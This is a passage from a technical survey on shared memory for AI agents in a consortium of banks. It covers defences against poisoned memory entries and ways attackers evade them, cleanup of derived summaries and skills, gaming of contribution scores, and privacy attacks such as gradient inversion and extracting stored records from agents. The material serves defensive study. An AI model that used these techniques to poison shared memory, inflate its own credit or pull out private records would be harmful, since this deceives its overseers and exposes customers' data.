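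Random draws also treat a lone true note like a lone poisoned one. If only one bank has reported that a registry drops the second surname, its note has the same 10.4 percent chance of appearing in most of the draws. Questions that need several entries together are harder still, because two particular notes out of 20 appear together in only about 5 percent of draws, and in at least three of five draws for only about one question in 750. RobustRAG has a similar problem when two passages that belong together end up in different groups. Voting on answers therefore works best for common questions that many entries answer independently.

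### Signs of coordination and disagreement

An attacker has to plant several entries to win such a vote, and doing so may leave traces. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) looks for these traces in the metadata of the entries retrieved for a question. It measures the share of entry pairs written close together in time, the overlap between writers, and the largest share of entries with the same context tag, such as a session name.

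In the MemShield example, an agent retrieves four entries, three of which one writer added within four seconds in a single session. Three of the six pairs are close in time, which gives 0.5. Two different writers among four entries also give 0.5, and three of the four entries sharing a session gives 0.75. A weighted combination of these comes to 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags the whole group without calling a language model. If MemShield doesn't flag a group, a model judge examines each entry.

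MemShield caught 99 percent of poisoned groups in tests with four small or medium-sized models. The judge alone caught 38 percent and the metadata test alone caught 99 percent, so the judge added almost nothing. On average, MemShield flagged 9.6 percent of clean groups, above its target of 8.2 percent, because the target covers only the judge and the metadata test adds more false alarms. An honest bank that uploads a month of lessons in one batch would leave much the same traces as the attacker in the example.

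Attackers can also hide the signs of coordination. MemShield's detection rate fell to 73 percent when they rotated writers, 87 percent when they spread out the timestamps, and 47 percent when they disguised all three signals. MemShield does not cover single poisoned entries because they involve no coordination.

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) retrieves related memories, has the agent reason from each one separately, and treats a line of reasoning that departs from the others as a warning. It stores the rejected reasoning as a lesson about what to avoid. Comparing the reasoning can expose a note that looks harmless until an agent applies it to a particular case. However, *MemForm* (2026) points out that the comparison is undefined when the agent retrieves only one record. An attacker can also plant enough consistent entries to form the consensus, which is how an attack in *Your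 Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) defeats A-MemGuard.

Independent results for A-MemGuard vary widely. Jiang and colleagues included it in their poisoned-email tests of PerMIT. The table shows attack success with a memory that retrieves past text by similarity, and includes a rival defence, LLM-Auditor.

| Model | No defence | A-MemGuard | LLM-Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
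| GLM-5 | 10% | 15% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 25% | 0% |

The five-point increases may be due to chance, but A-MemGuard clearly did little to help Kimi. This may be because a planted email on an unusual subject has no related memories that contradict it.

Sharma also tested a simplified version of A-MemGuard, which let through 3.8 percent of attacks, compared with 8.0 percent for SMSR in the same test. This version compared an answer based on memory with one based on the model's general knowledge, and used the general answer if they differed. The model can't know a company's policies from general knowledge, so this method works against false policies but would probably reject true ones too, which defeats the purpose of a shared memory.

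A suspicious entry can also lose influence gradually. DREAM, the system presented in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), gives each entry a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies its relevance by that weight at retrieval. It adds random noise to the entries' embeddings and lowers the weight of entries that respond unusually. On an agent that queries hospital records, it reduced the success of trigger-phrase attacks by more than 95 percent. A wrongly suspected entry can recover, unlike a deleted one. But an entry regains weight only if it also has a record of being useful. All others fade, including true notes about registries that agents rarely deal with.

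### Removing what a bad entry left behind

Summaries and skills made from a bad entry can remain after the entry is deleted. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SkillJack* with two systems that turn records of past tasks into skills. In one system, skills derived from poisoned records led to a policy violation in 10 of 25 tasks. After the researchers deleted the original records, violations still occurred in 8 of the 25, which the paper reports as 80 percent of attacks surviving deletion. The sample is small, and the researchers judged violations from the selected skills without carrying out the actions. Still, the result is unsurprising, because deleting the records leaves the skill library unchanged.

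The conversion also hid the attack. A model judge flagged 98.5 percent of the poisoned records but only 11.4 percent of the skills made from them. Summaries are also hard to check. *MemLineage* (2026) observes that a model's summary of poisoned text is a genuine summary, so nothing in its content alone can show that anything is wrong. A coordinator needs to know which entries the summary came from.

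Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, use these links to clean up a store in four steps:

1. Trace every item derived from the bad entry, directly or through other items.
2. Withdraw all of them at once, before repairing any.
3. Rebuild the items that still have enough sound material behind them.
4. Test each rebuilt item, and republish it only if it passes and everything it depends on has been repaired too.

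If a poisoned note said that sole traders need no ownership check, the coordinator would withdraw the note, any summary that repeated it, and any skill based on that summary. It could then rebuild the summary from the remaining notes and the skill from the new summary.

Without such a procedure, six existing memory systems left 69.8 to 94.3 percent of affected items available to agents. MemoRepair left none, which is guaranteed if the links are complete. But much of the material stayed out of service, because the system republished only 5 to 45 percent of the items it had considered repairable, depending on the benchmark and the reason for the repair.

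Missing links quickly weaken the guarantee. Removing 1 percent of links at random left 17.7 percent of affected items available, and removing 5 percent left 61.8 percent. These figures are about what we would expect if tracing each item depended on 19 links in a row, since the chance that all 19 survive a 1 percent loss is $0.99^{19} \approx 0.83$. In practice the losses may not be random, since writers can leave out their sources.

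An agent may have acted on the bad entry, so its answers and plans need correcting too. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, trace a faulty memory through the agent's claims, plans, tool calls and new memories. Their system keeps any step with independent support and reruns only the affected steps that matter for the final answer. They tested it with GPT-4o on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. "Failed again" is the share of recovered cases in which the same question later produced another wrong answer from the repaired memory.

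| Repair | Recovered | Failed again | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the retrieved memories | 34.0% | 43.1% | 4.1 |
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Trace and rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Trace and rerun most steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

A correct answer straight after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the memory is clean. Rerunning most steps made the repair last much better but took four times as many model calls. Outdated records caused most of the failures that returned, and 78.1 percent of the recovered cases involving them failed again. The experiment provides less evidence about stores full of poisoned summaries, because 141 of the 143 suspect derived memories had some independent support and the system kept them.

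Wang and colleagues identified the faulty memories for each method. In a real store, someone has to find them first and may wrongly blame the model instead. Rolling back the agent's records cannot recall an email or reverse a payment, so those need separate remedies, such as a refund.

Restoring a copy of the store from before the bad entry arrived avoids having to trace its descendants. It removes them all from the store, including those with missing links, but also discards every honest update made since. If a poisoned skill went unnoticed for three months, a consortium of banks would lose three months of lessons. The coordinator could run the discarded updates through its checks again, though a poisoned summary that passed once may well pass again. Restoring the shared store also does not remove any copies from the banks' own memories. Each bank would have to find and remove those itself,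 and the coordinator could not check that it had.

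## Measuring contributions and catching free-riders

A shared store with no poisoned entries can still fail if its members take lessons but contribute few. Suppose a bank loses 2 units by writing up a lesson, counting staff time and what the lesson reveals about its business, and each of 19 other banks gains 1 unit from reading it. The group would gain 17 units overall, but the bank that wrote the lesson would get nothing to offset its loss, because it already knows the lesson.

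In Yang and colleagues' formal model, a selfish contributor maximises its own agent's performance minus its own costs. Since its uploads mainly help others, it uploads as little as possible. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, add that members must commit computing and communication resources immediately, while the benefits are often late, uncertain and shared with everyone. Members with the best data may be the least willing to join, because much of what they receive in return is lower quality.

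### What members gain and what they give

Yang and colleagues assume that a rational contributor $k$ joins only if

$$CG_k = U_k(A_k^{+}) - U_k(A_k^{\text{loc}}) \;\geq\; 0$$

Here $U_k$ is an agent's average score on contributor $k$'s own tasks, $A_k^{+}$ is the contributor's agent after sharing, and $A_k^{\text{loc}}$ is the agent it would have had alone. If a bank's agent correctly handles 80 percent of applications alone and 86 percent with the shared lessons, the bank gains 6 percentage points. The held-out gate described earlier makes a loss unlikely. But a bank that uploads nothing gains about as much, so this condition explains why banks join but gives them no reason to contribute.

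To measure what one member does for another, Yang and colleagues compare the receiver's agent with a version built without the sender's updates:

$$I_{j\to k} = U_k(A_k^{+}) - U_k(A_k^{+\setminus j})$$

If bank B's agent would score 83 percent without bank A's lessons and scores 86 percent with them, A contributes 3 points to B. Improvement is mutual when B also contributes something to A. A contribution can be negative, for example if A's rule about lockouts misleads B's agent. Measuring contributions also takes a lot of work, because twenty banks form 380 ordered pairs, and each pair requires a separately rebuilt agent and round of tests.

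The usual remedy for free-riding is to reward contributions with money or access to a better model. In a reverse auction, which Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe as the most common kind in federated learning, contributors name a price for their updates and the coordinator buys the cheapest. A free-rider has almost no costs and can underbid everyone, so the coordinator still has to measure the value of the updates it buys.

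### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Let $N$ be the set of all $K$ contributors and $v(S)$ the value of a store built only from the updates of group $S$, such as an agent's score on test tasks. The leave-one-out value of contributor $k$ is the loss from removing it:

$$\text{LOO}(k) = v(N) - v(N\setminus\{k\})$$

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages the contributor's effect over every group it could join:

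$$\text{SV}(k) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{k\}} \frac{v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)}{\binom{K-1}{|S|}}$$

A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount its arrival adds to the store's value when contributors arrive in a random order. It is the only way to divide the total so that the shares add up to the whole, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, a contributor that never adds anything gets nothing, and shares from separate tasks can be added together.

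Suppose agents A and B each post the same note, worth 10, and agent C posts nothing useful. Removing any one of them leaves the total value unchanged, so all three have a leave-one-out value of 0. The Shapley value averages what each agent adds over every order of arrival. Whichever of A and B comes first adds 10, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so A and B get 5 each and C gets 0.

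Now A registers a clone that posts the note again. The three identities split the 10 units equally, so A's two collect 6.67 and B's share falls to 3.33, although the clone's post added no new information. With nine identities, A would collect 9 of the 10 units.

| Situation | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Only A has the note | A 10, B 0, C 0 | A 10, B 0, C 0 |
| A and B post the same note | 0 for everyone | A 5, B 5, C 0 |
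| A adds a clone | 0 for everyone | A 6.67 in total, B 3.33, C 0 |
| C posts a copy of A's and B's note | 0 for everyone | 3.33 each |
| A and B hold two halves that are useless apart | A 10, B 10, C 0 | A 5, B 5, C 0 |

Leave-one-out gives a Sybil attacker no profit here, but it lets a spiteful rival wipe out A's reward by copying A's note. It also gives too much reward for notes that are useful only together, a total of 20 units for a store worth 10. The Shapley value avoids both problems, but it is vulnerable to clones because it treats every identity as a separate contributor. The coordinator could fix this by counting all of an owner's identities as one, if it can find out who owns them. It could also reward only the first bank to post a note, but then B would get nothing for a lesson it had learned independently, and every bank would have a reason to post before checking.

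Computing exact Shapley values requires scoring every possible group of contributors, which means 1,024 groups for ten contributors and over a million for twenty. With numerical updates, the coordinator can avoid training a new model for each group by averaging the updates it already has from that group and testing the result. GTG-Shapley, a common approximation, samples some of the possible orders in which contributors could be added, skips rounds in which the model barely improved, and stops working through an order once further contributors add almost nothing. Leave-one-out needs only $K+1$ tests for $K$ contributors. Another family of scores measures how closely each update points in the direction of the combined one, which requires no test data.

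Testing notes and skills doesn't require retraining a model, but every test means running an agent. Sampling 100 orders of 20 banks produces close to 2,000 different versions of the store, and testing each on 500 tasks would take nearly a million runs.

### Free-riding on numerical updates

Federations of companies often rely on contracts, which oblige members to train the shared model but don't show whether they did. A free-rider that returns the model unchanged passes checks for abnormal updates, but the coordinator can catch it by checking whether its update is zero. The free-rider can evade that check by adding a little random noise.

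A free-rider that replays past changes to the shared model is harder to spot. If a weight rose from 3.0 to 3.2 in the last round, the free-rider sends back 3.4. Training often continues in roughly the same direction, so the replayed change can resemble honest work. Several free-riders doing this would send identical updates, but they can hide this by adding different noise.

*Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* presents S2-WEF, a method that looks for such replays. It works as follows:

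1. For each weight in the model's second-to-last layer, a contributor counts how many of its training steps changed that weight by more than the average amount. It sends these counts along with its update.
2. The coordinator knows the past shared models, so it can calculate the counts that a replay would produce. It measures how closely each contributor's counts match them.
3. It also measures how far each contributor's counts differ from everyone else's, which helps to expose random noise.
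4. It sorts contributors into two groups using both measures, if they separate clearly. It flags the more unusual group only if at least half of its members also exceed a threshold on one of the measures. The coordinator recalculates both thresholds each round from that round's scores.

The tests of S2-WEF used ten contributors, one of whom trained honestly for two rounds and then stopped. The 40 settings covered four datasets, five kinds of free-riding, and both similar and differing data across contributors. F1, also used in the tests of Cairn, was at least 0.90 in 39 settings and 0.86 in the other. An older method that only compares contributors with each other scored zero against replays in two of the settings with differing data. S2-WEF also worked in further tests where free-riders made up 40 percent of the group.

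It also raises false alarms. When nobody was free-riding, it flagged 8.8 percent of contributors per round on a table of census records and 9.7 percent on CIFAR-10. In a group of ten honest banks, that is nearly one false alarm a round. A single mistake does little damage, because the coordinator leaves the flagged update out of the average but still sends the shared model to the contributor. But a consortium that fined members after one alarm would soon fine honest ones. Contributors also supply the counts themselves, so a free-rider that learned to imitate honest counts could be harder to catch.

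Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy*, measure how varied an update is. For a model that sorts images into classes, the final layer of the update is a matrix $M$ with one row per class. The coordinator computes $MM^{\top}$, scales its eigenvalues $p_j$ to add up to 1, and calculates

$$S = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

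The entropy is close to 0 for an update that concentrates on one class and $\ln 10$, about 2.3, for one that spreads evenly over ten unrelated directions. The idea is that a contributor with varied data changes many parts of the final layer. Ukaye and colleagues also combine this entropy with a measure of agreement with the shared update.

The combined score's correlation with the accuracy each contributor reached by training alone was 0.74 to 0.97 across ten uneven splits of two image datasets. For an older score based only on similarity to the average, the correlation ranged from −0.07 to 0.95. On handwriting from 100 contributors, the combined score's correlation was only 0.40. The accuracy a contributor reaches alone is also an imperfect measure of contribution, since two banks with identical data would both do well on it.

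In their experiment, one of five contributors was a free-rider that padded a very small dataset with copies to make it look as large as the others'. Over five runs on CIFAR-10, the scores identified it well from the middle of training onwards, but in early rounds they sometimes pointed to honest contributors. This free-rider still trained its model, however. Another could submit random noise, which should have high entropy because it is spread over many directions. Measuring agreement with the shared update would help against noise, but a replayed update would probably score well on both entropy and agreement.

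### How contributors can inflate their scores

Contributors who are paid according to a score have a reason to game it. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that does this without the attacker doing any training. The attacker keeps the last few shared models, predicts the next one from their trend, and submits the predicted change as its own work. The prediction resembles the combined result because it is based on models that everyone else helped train.

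Xu and colleagues tested this with ten contributors and five scoring methods, including leave-one-out and a version of the Shapley value. The attacker was the contributor with the lowest honest score. Under one scoring method, on a set of small photographs, the attacker rose from last place to second, while replaying the last change with noise left it in last place. In further tests with up to 50 contributors, the attacker ranked first in 14 of 18 settings. The forgery took 0.004 seconds per round on one model, compared with 1.10 seconds for real training.

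The money involved is smaller than the jump in rank suggests. The attacker in second place had 10.8 percent of the total score, compared with 10 percent for an equal share among ten. But the attack would be hard to notice from the model's performance. Final accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the best result, and sometimes rose because the attacker's poor data no longer went into the model. Six countermeasures failed to stop the attack, including versions of Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. Those rules screen out updates far from the centre, and a forecast of the combined model is likely to lie close to it. The 40 settings used to test S2-WEF did not include ACE.

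Scores can also be misleading when nobody is cheating. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) gave five contributors very different amounts of image data and combined their updates by federated averaging. They compared scores based on similarity to the shared update with GTG-Shapley estimates, scaling each set to sum to 1.

| Contributor | Share of the data | Similarity score | Shapley estimate |
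|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 0.170 | 0.201 |
| 2 | 51.1% | 0.556 | 0.187 |
| 3 | 14.0% | 0.128 | 0.195 |
| 4 | 6.1% | 0.054 | 0.198 |
| 5 | 10.3% | 0.091 | 0.219 |

The contributor with half of the data would receive 56 percent of the rewards under one method and 19 percent under the other. The Shapley estimates varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between runs, so the differences among them mean little. If a consortium had not agreed on a method beforehand, its members would have good reason to dispute how the rewards were divided.

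The rule for combining updates also affects contribution scores. In another test, the first contributor had correct labels, the fifth had entirely random ones, and the others fell in between. With federated averaging, the first contributor's similarity score was 0.215 and the fifth's was 0.173. With Krum, the fifth scored higher, at 0.212 compared with 0.188 for the first. Pejo and colleagues suspect that Krum had trouble choosing an update when nearly everyone's data were noisy. Because Krum returns a single contributor's update, a poor choice distorts every score based on similarity to the result. A coordinator that adopts a robust rule for security may therefore also change which contributors get paid.

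Pejo and colleagues also designed two attacks for an attacker who can see the coordinator's test data and everyone else's updates before submitting. One raises the attacker's own score by fitting its update to the test data. Over several rounds on the census records, it raised the attacker's Shapley estimate by an average of 236 percent when contributors had similar data and 39 percent when their data differed. The leave-one-out value rose by more than 2,000 percent in both cases, though it started very small.

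This attack tended to improve the shared model, and Pejo and colleagues argue that the attacker deserves the higher score under the agreed measure. That seems too generous if the measure is meant to reflect performance on new cases, because an update fitted to known test questions may do worse on others. Keeping the test data secret and replacing them regularly would make this attack harder.

The other attack lowers a rival's score and needed only 1 to 3 percent of the test data. On unevenly divided pictures of clothing, repeated attacks reduced the victim's Shapley estimate by about 36 percent. However, the attacker's own score always fell by more than the victim's, and the shared model got steadily worse, so the attack suits a competitor willing to accept both losses. A coordinator would also notice the model's decline.

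### A live scheme that pays for updates

Some open training projects already pay strangers for updates. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe Gauntlet, the system they used to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model. Anyone could join without approval, and participants received tokens on Bittensor, a blockchain network for AI work.

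A program called a validator measures how much an update $\Delta$ reduces the model's error $L$ on a random sample of data $D$:

$$\text{LossScore}(\Delta, D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D)$$

where $\theta$ is the current model and $\beta$ is a small step size. The scores fluctuate from round to round, but the ranking within a round is more informative. The validator therefore compares five contributors per round and feeds their ranking into a rating system of the kind used for competitive games.

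Contributors can see each other's updates, so they could earn a good rating by copying one. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each contributor its own portion of the training data every round. An update should reduce the error more on data its sender trained on than on other data. The validator keeps a running average of the result:

$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big(\text{LossScore}(\Delta, D_{\text{assigned}}) - \text{LossScore}(\Delta, D_{\text{random}})\big)$$

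The sign is $+1$ if the update helps more on the assigned data and $-1$ if it helps less. An honest contributor's $\mu$ becomes positive over time, while a copier's stays near 0 because the copied update came from someone else's data. Each contributor's score is its $\mu$ multiplied by its rating. The validator also runs quick checks for late, missing or badly formatted updates and for contributors working on an outdated model. Each failure multiplies $\mu$ by 0.75, so five in a row cut it to about 24 percent of its earlier value.

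To discourage owners from splitting their computers among several identities, Gauntlet subtracts the lowest score from each contributor's score and pays in proportion to the square of the result. If an owner's computers earn 2 points above the lowest score as one identity, the payment is proportional to 4. Splitting them into two identities with 1 point each reduces that to 2. Squaring alone would not stop an owner from duplicating an identity without doing extra computation, since two identities with 2 points each would raise the total to 8. The assigned data are meant to prevent this, but an owner could in principle train one update on the data assigned to both identities and submit it twice, and the sign test alone would accept both copies.

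The project ran for 20,000 rounds and used the 15 highest-scoring contributors' updates in each. Lidin and colleagues found the model competitive with one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. They warn that one extreme update can do damage before the system lowers its sender's score, so they scale all updates to the same length before combining them. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes Gauntlet's later use in training a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, again with contributors who needed no permission to join.

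*Bittensor Protocol* (2025) analysed nearly two years of data from all active projects on the wider network and found that earnings depended strongly on stake, the tokens a participant had committed, and only weakly on measured performance. Gauntlet may still have ranked its contributors well, but a good score provides little incentive if the network pays for something else.

Gauntlet also depends on public training text. A validator can assign a passage to a contributor and check the resulting update because the validator has the passage too. A consortium of banks can neither assign private customer records to its members nor test updates on them, because it may not see those records.

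### Credit for notes and skills

When updates are text, a free-rider can reword another bank's note, copy an entry from a public manual, or post advice that every agent already follows, such as "check the registry before deciding". None of these requires imitating training, and paying for each accepted note would encourage all three.

A novelty test would reject notes that resemble existing ones. Yang and colleagues express it as

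$$\max_y\, \text{sim}(z, y) < \nu$$

where $z$ is the new note, $y$ is any note the receiver already has, and $\nu$ is a threshold. They offer this as a rule of thumb for useful transfer, not as a defence against cheating. If the coordinator measures similarity with embeddings, the test has the weakness that Cao found with negation, and could reject an important correction as a duplicate while accepting a reworded copy. Novelty is also no proof of value, since an invented fact about a registry would be new to everyone.

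The coordinator could instead credit agents for results. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) scores each entry by the average reward on tasks for which the agent retrieved it. The paper points out that this average does not show what the entry caused. Entries retrieved together all get the same outcome.

A note's average success rate also depends on how difficult the cases are in which agents retrieve it. Suppose agents retrieve the advice to check the registry in ordinary cases and succeed 95 percent of the time, as they would without it. They retrieve the note about the missing second surname only in difficult cases, where it raises success from 20 to 60 percent. The average would rank the registry advice higher, even though only the surname note improved results.

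A fairer test would compare results with and without the note on the same kind of case. Banks could do this on past applications, so no customer would be harmed by withholding a note. But the records are private, so each bank would have to run the test and report the result itself. A bank could understate how much a competitor's note helped, and two friendly banks could exaggerate the value of each other's notes.

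Other methods use a language model to assign credit. *SkillsVote* (2026) has a model divide a finished task into subtasks and judge what was responsible for each outcome, using the record of the agent's actions and the test results. It has a separate label for skills that the agent viewed but didn't use, so a skill should get no credit just for having an attractive title. In *MASkills* (2026), a model considers each skill that a team of agents used and judges how the task would have gone without it. It can conclude that the skill helped, was redundant or caused a failure. This takes much less computation than running the task again, but it relies entirely on the model's judgement of what would have happened.

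*Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) makes such judgements easier to check. Its method, GRSE, ties each judgement to a type of failure and to particular steps in the record, and gives more weight to conclusions supported by several different questions. GRSE did better than MASkills on a test of questions that require several facts, and in all but one category of a test of memory for long conversations. It also identified and removed harmful skills that MASkills kept. These methods are meant to improve a team of cooperating agents, but if payment depended on the result, a contributor could add text to a skill praising its usefulness to the model judging it.

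It may also take a long time to learn whether an update deserves credit. A bank might post a rule about sole traders in January and learn only from an audit in June whether it prevented mistakes. By then, agents may have merged the rule into a summary and built a skill on the summary. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, concludes that the effects of storing and updating memories extend far beyond the period that current methods usually consider. It also finds that researchers use such different tasks and measures that comparing their methods is nearly impossible.

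One approach, used by a system called MemQ, is to pass credit back along provenance links. If agents succeed with a summary, some of the credit goes to the notes it came from. A free-rider could take the original author's credit by rewording a note and leaving out the link.

Nobody appears to have tested these credit methods against contributors who paraphrase, copy or pad entries to earn more credit. Gauntlet's check on assigned data also has no equivalent for notes, because the coordinator cannot assign a bank an experience and then check whether its note came from that experience. A consortium can record who posted first and have people examine disputed copies, but the error rates of these administrative measures are unknown.

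### Low value and harm are different things

A contribution score estimates how useful a contributor's updates are, so a malicious contributor can still score highly. For example, a skill might help in ordinary cases but also approve its author's fraudulent company. The score can miss the fraudulent approvals, as the held-out gate can, and the author would then collect a large reward.

An attacker can also look like an average member. Pejo and colleagues included one contributor that deliberately trained on false labels. With Zeno, a robust rule that tests updates on trusted data, the attacker's Shapley estimate was 0.210, while those of the four honest contributors ranged from 0.186 to 0.209. These differences were well within the variation between runs, so the estimates could not separate the attacker from the others. Pejo and colleagues explain that a robust rule weakens the attacker's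 influence, which leaves less harm for the Shapley estimate to measure. The similarity score did rank the attacker last, although the same kind of score can penalise an honest contributor with unusual data.

Honest contributors can score zero because their lessons duplicate someone else's, or because the test tasks don't include the cases their lessons are about. The bank that reported the missing second surname would score zero on any test without customers from that country. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) tests for this difficulty by placing a free-rider alongside an honest contributor who holds rare but informative classes of data. A detector that passes tests only when all the honest members are alike could drive away the members a shared store needs most.

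A low score may therefore justify a smaller payment, but excluding someone requires separate evidence of harm or deception. In the example where A and B post the same note, everyone has a leave-one-out value of zero. A coordinator that expelled every member with that score would remove both A and B and lose the note, which is worth 10.

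## What shared updates reveal about private data

An honest contributor risks exposing information about its customers or its business with every update, and the size of the risk depends partly on who receives the update. A free-rider that uploads nothing avoids this risk.

The coordinator is in the best position to attack, because it normally sees each contributor's update separately. *TIGER* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of hostile coordinator. An honest-but-curious coordinator follows the protocol but tries to infer private data from the updates it receives. A malicious one alters the shared model so that the updates reveal more, although contributors who inspect the model may notice. Another contributor often sees only the combined result, but it can subtract its own update, which in a group of two leaves exactly the other member's update. If the updates are text, anyone who can read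 the store can attack, and so can some people who can only ask an agent questions.

### Recovering training data from gradients

Gradient inversion recovers the examples behind a numerical update. The attacker knows the shared model $w$ and the gradient $g$ that a bank sent, and searches for an example $x$ that would have produced the same gradient:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \lVert \nabla_w L(w; x) - g \rVert^2$$

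Here $L$ is the model's error on the example. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a random example.
2. Calculate the gradient that the model would produce for it.
3. Measure how far this gradient is from $g$.
4. Adjust the example to reduce the distance, and repeat until it stops shrinking.

Zhu and colleagues recovered images this way in 2019. Text is harder to recover because a word cannot change by a small amount. Later attacks therefore alternated between adjusting numbers and trying real words.

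Some newer attacks calculate the data directly. In many networks, a neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a number called a bias. For a single example, each weight's gradient equals the bias gradient times the matching input, so dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the exact inputs. If the bias gradient is 0.5 and the weight gradients are 0.1 and 0.35, the inputs are 0.2 and 0.7. With several examples, the division gives a mixture of the inputs that activated the neuron.

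*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker can use these mixtures to recover text from adapters. The attacker checks whether the vector for each word in the model's vocabulary could be built from the mixtures, which gives an unordered list of the words in the training batch. The attacker then assembles plausible sentences from the list and runs each one through the model. If the resulting internal vectors fit the gradients of an adapter deeper in the network, the sentence was very probably in the batch.

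In tests on BERT, GPT-2 Large and Qwen2.5-7B, the attack recovered nearly every word and word pair from batches of up to eight short texts. The coordinator only had to observe the updates. With Qwen, the attack still worked on batches of 128 texts. With GPT-2, it failed completely on two of the three datasets once batches reached 64 texts, because an adapter can reveal only as many distinct words as it has neurons in its narrowest layer. The main tests used fairly wide adapters, and narrower ones leaked less.

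The attack does not apply directly to LoRA adapters. DAGER, an earlier attack that also only observes, works on LoRA if a batch contains no more tokens than the rank of the LoRA matrices, which is usually between 1 and 64. Most real batches are larger. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) avoids this limit by assuming a malicious coordinator that hands out a tampered model and tampered LoRA matrices. Each column of one matrix then exposes the token at a chosen position, and the attack uses many layers to reach more positions. A bank could detect a tampered base model by getting the original from its publisher and comparing checksums. Tampering with the LoRA matrices would be harder to spot because they change every round.

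Noise and pruning can stop these attacks, but the amounts needed badly damage the model. When Chen and colleagues deleted the smallest 90 percent of gradient entries, their attack still recovered 60 to 65 percent of the text. Deleting 99.9 percent reduced this to under 5 percent but left the model little to learn from. A small amount of random noise had no effect on the attack, and enough noise to stop it made the model unusable. In this experiment the coordinator added the noise after combining the updates, which would not protect a bank from the coordinator. For that, each bank would have to add its own noise before uploading, which usually reduces accuracy more.

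### Testing for a customer or a type of customer

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a company's application, and wants to know whether a bank trained on it. The attacker measures the model's error on that record before and after the bank's update, and does the same for similar records that the bank never had. If the error falls much more on the target record, the bank probably trained on it. Gauntlet uses the same effect to check whether contributors trained on their assigned data.

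An early version of the attack, published by Shokri and colleagues in 2016, needed only the model's outputs. The attacker trains imitation models on its own data and records their confidence on examples that were and weren't in their training sets. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups by confidence and applies it to the real model's outputs. The attack works best when a model has been trained many times on a few examples, which can easily happen when a small bank fine-tunes on its own cases.

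Property inference looks for a fact about the whole dataset, such as whether a bank has started serving gambling companies. The attacker collects its own examples and builds many datasets, some with gambling companies and some without. It trains the current shared model on each dataset separately and keeps the resulting updates. It then trains a classifier to tell the two groups of updates apart and applies it to the bank's real update. The result might reveal the bank's plans to a competitor even if it identifies no individual customer.

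### Text that needs no decoding

An attacker who receives text can read it without any of this work. A note about transliteration might include a customer's name as its example. A tool description might list the fields of an internal database, including one that marks applicants under investigation. A licence-checking skill might show the order of a bank's checks and the threshold for calling a human reviewer, which would help a fraudster stay just below it.

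In *Federated Agent Optimization*, Yang and colleagues list similar risks for every kind of update. Shared prompts can retain the private examples used to write them, and scores can reveal the outcomes of individual cases. Even the harmless note about a registry that drops the second surname shows competitors that its author has customers from that country.

### Getting an agent to repeat its memory

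An agent's memory can also leak private records that were never uploaded as updates. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested this on agents that save users' past requests and retrieve similar ones as examples. The attacker, who could only send requests, asked for the retrieved examples in a form the agent normally outputs, such as text in a shop's search box.

With 30 such requests, the attacker recovered 50 of 200 stored requests from a health-records agent and 26 of 200 from a shopping agent, both running on GPT-4o. The agents returned nearly everything they retrieved, and the main limit was that different attack requests kept retrieving the same stored requests. When the health-records agent retrieved stored requests by comparing their meaning instead of their spelling, the number recovered fell from 50 to between 20 and 27, depending on the encoder. The attacker recovered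 more stored requests from larger memories, but a smaller share of the total.

Giving each user a separate memory blocks this attack, but *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) found that stored records can still leak through the external tools an agent calls. Its attack recovered up to 80 percent of stored records with unlimited triggering user requests, and 47 percent with only 20. An operator therefore has to control what an agent sends to tools as well as what it tells users.

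Agents can also leak secrets to each other while working together. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent a document with invented personal details. A second agent, the attacker, tried to obtain them by presenting its questions as necessary for a shared task. The agents exchanged messages for up to ten rounds. The table shows the share of details that the attacker obtained in groups of four agents.

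| Who can talk to whom | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 29.7% | 16.5% | 4.7% |
| Neighbours in a chain | 19.2% | 11.9% | 3.2% |
| Parents and children in a tree | 17.5% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

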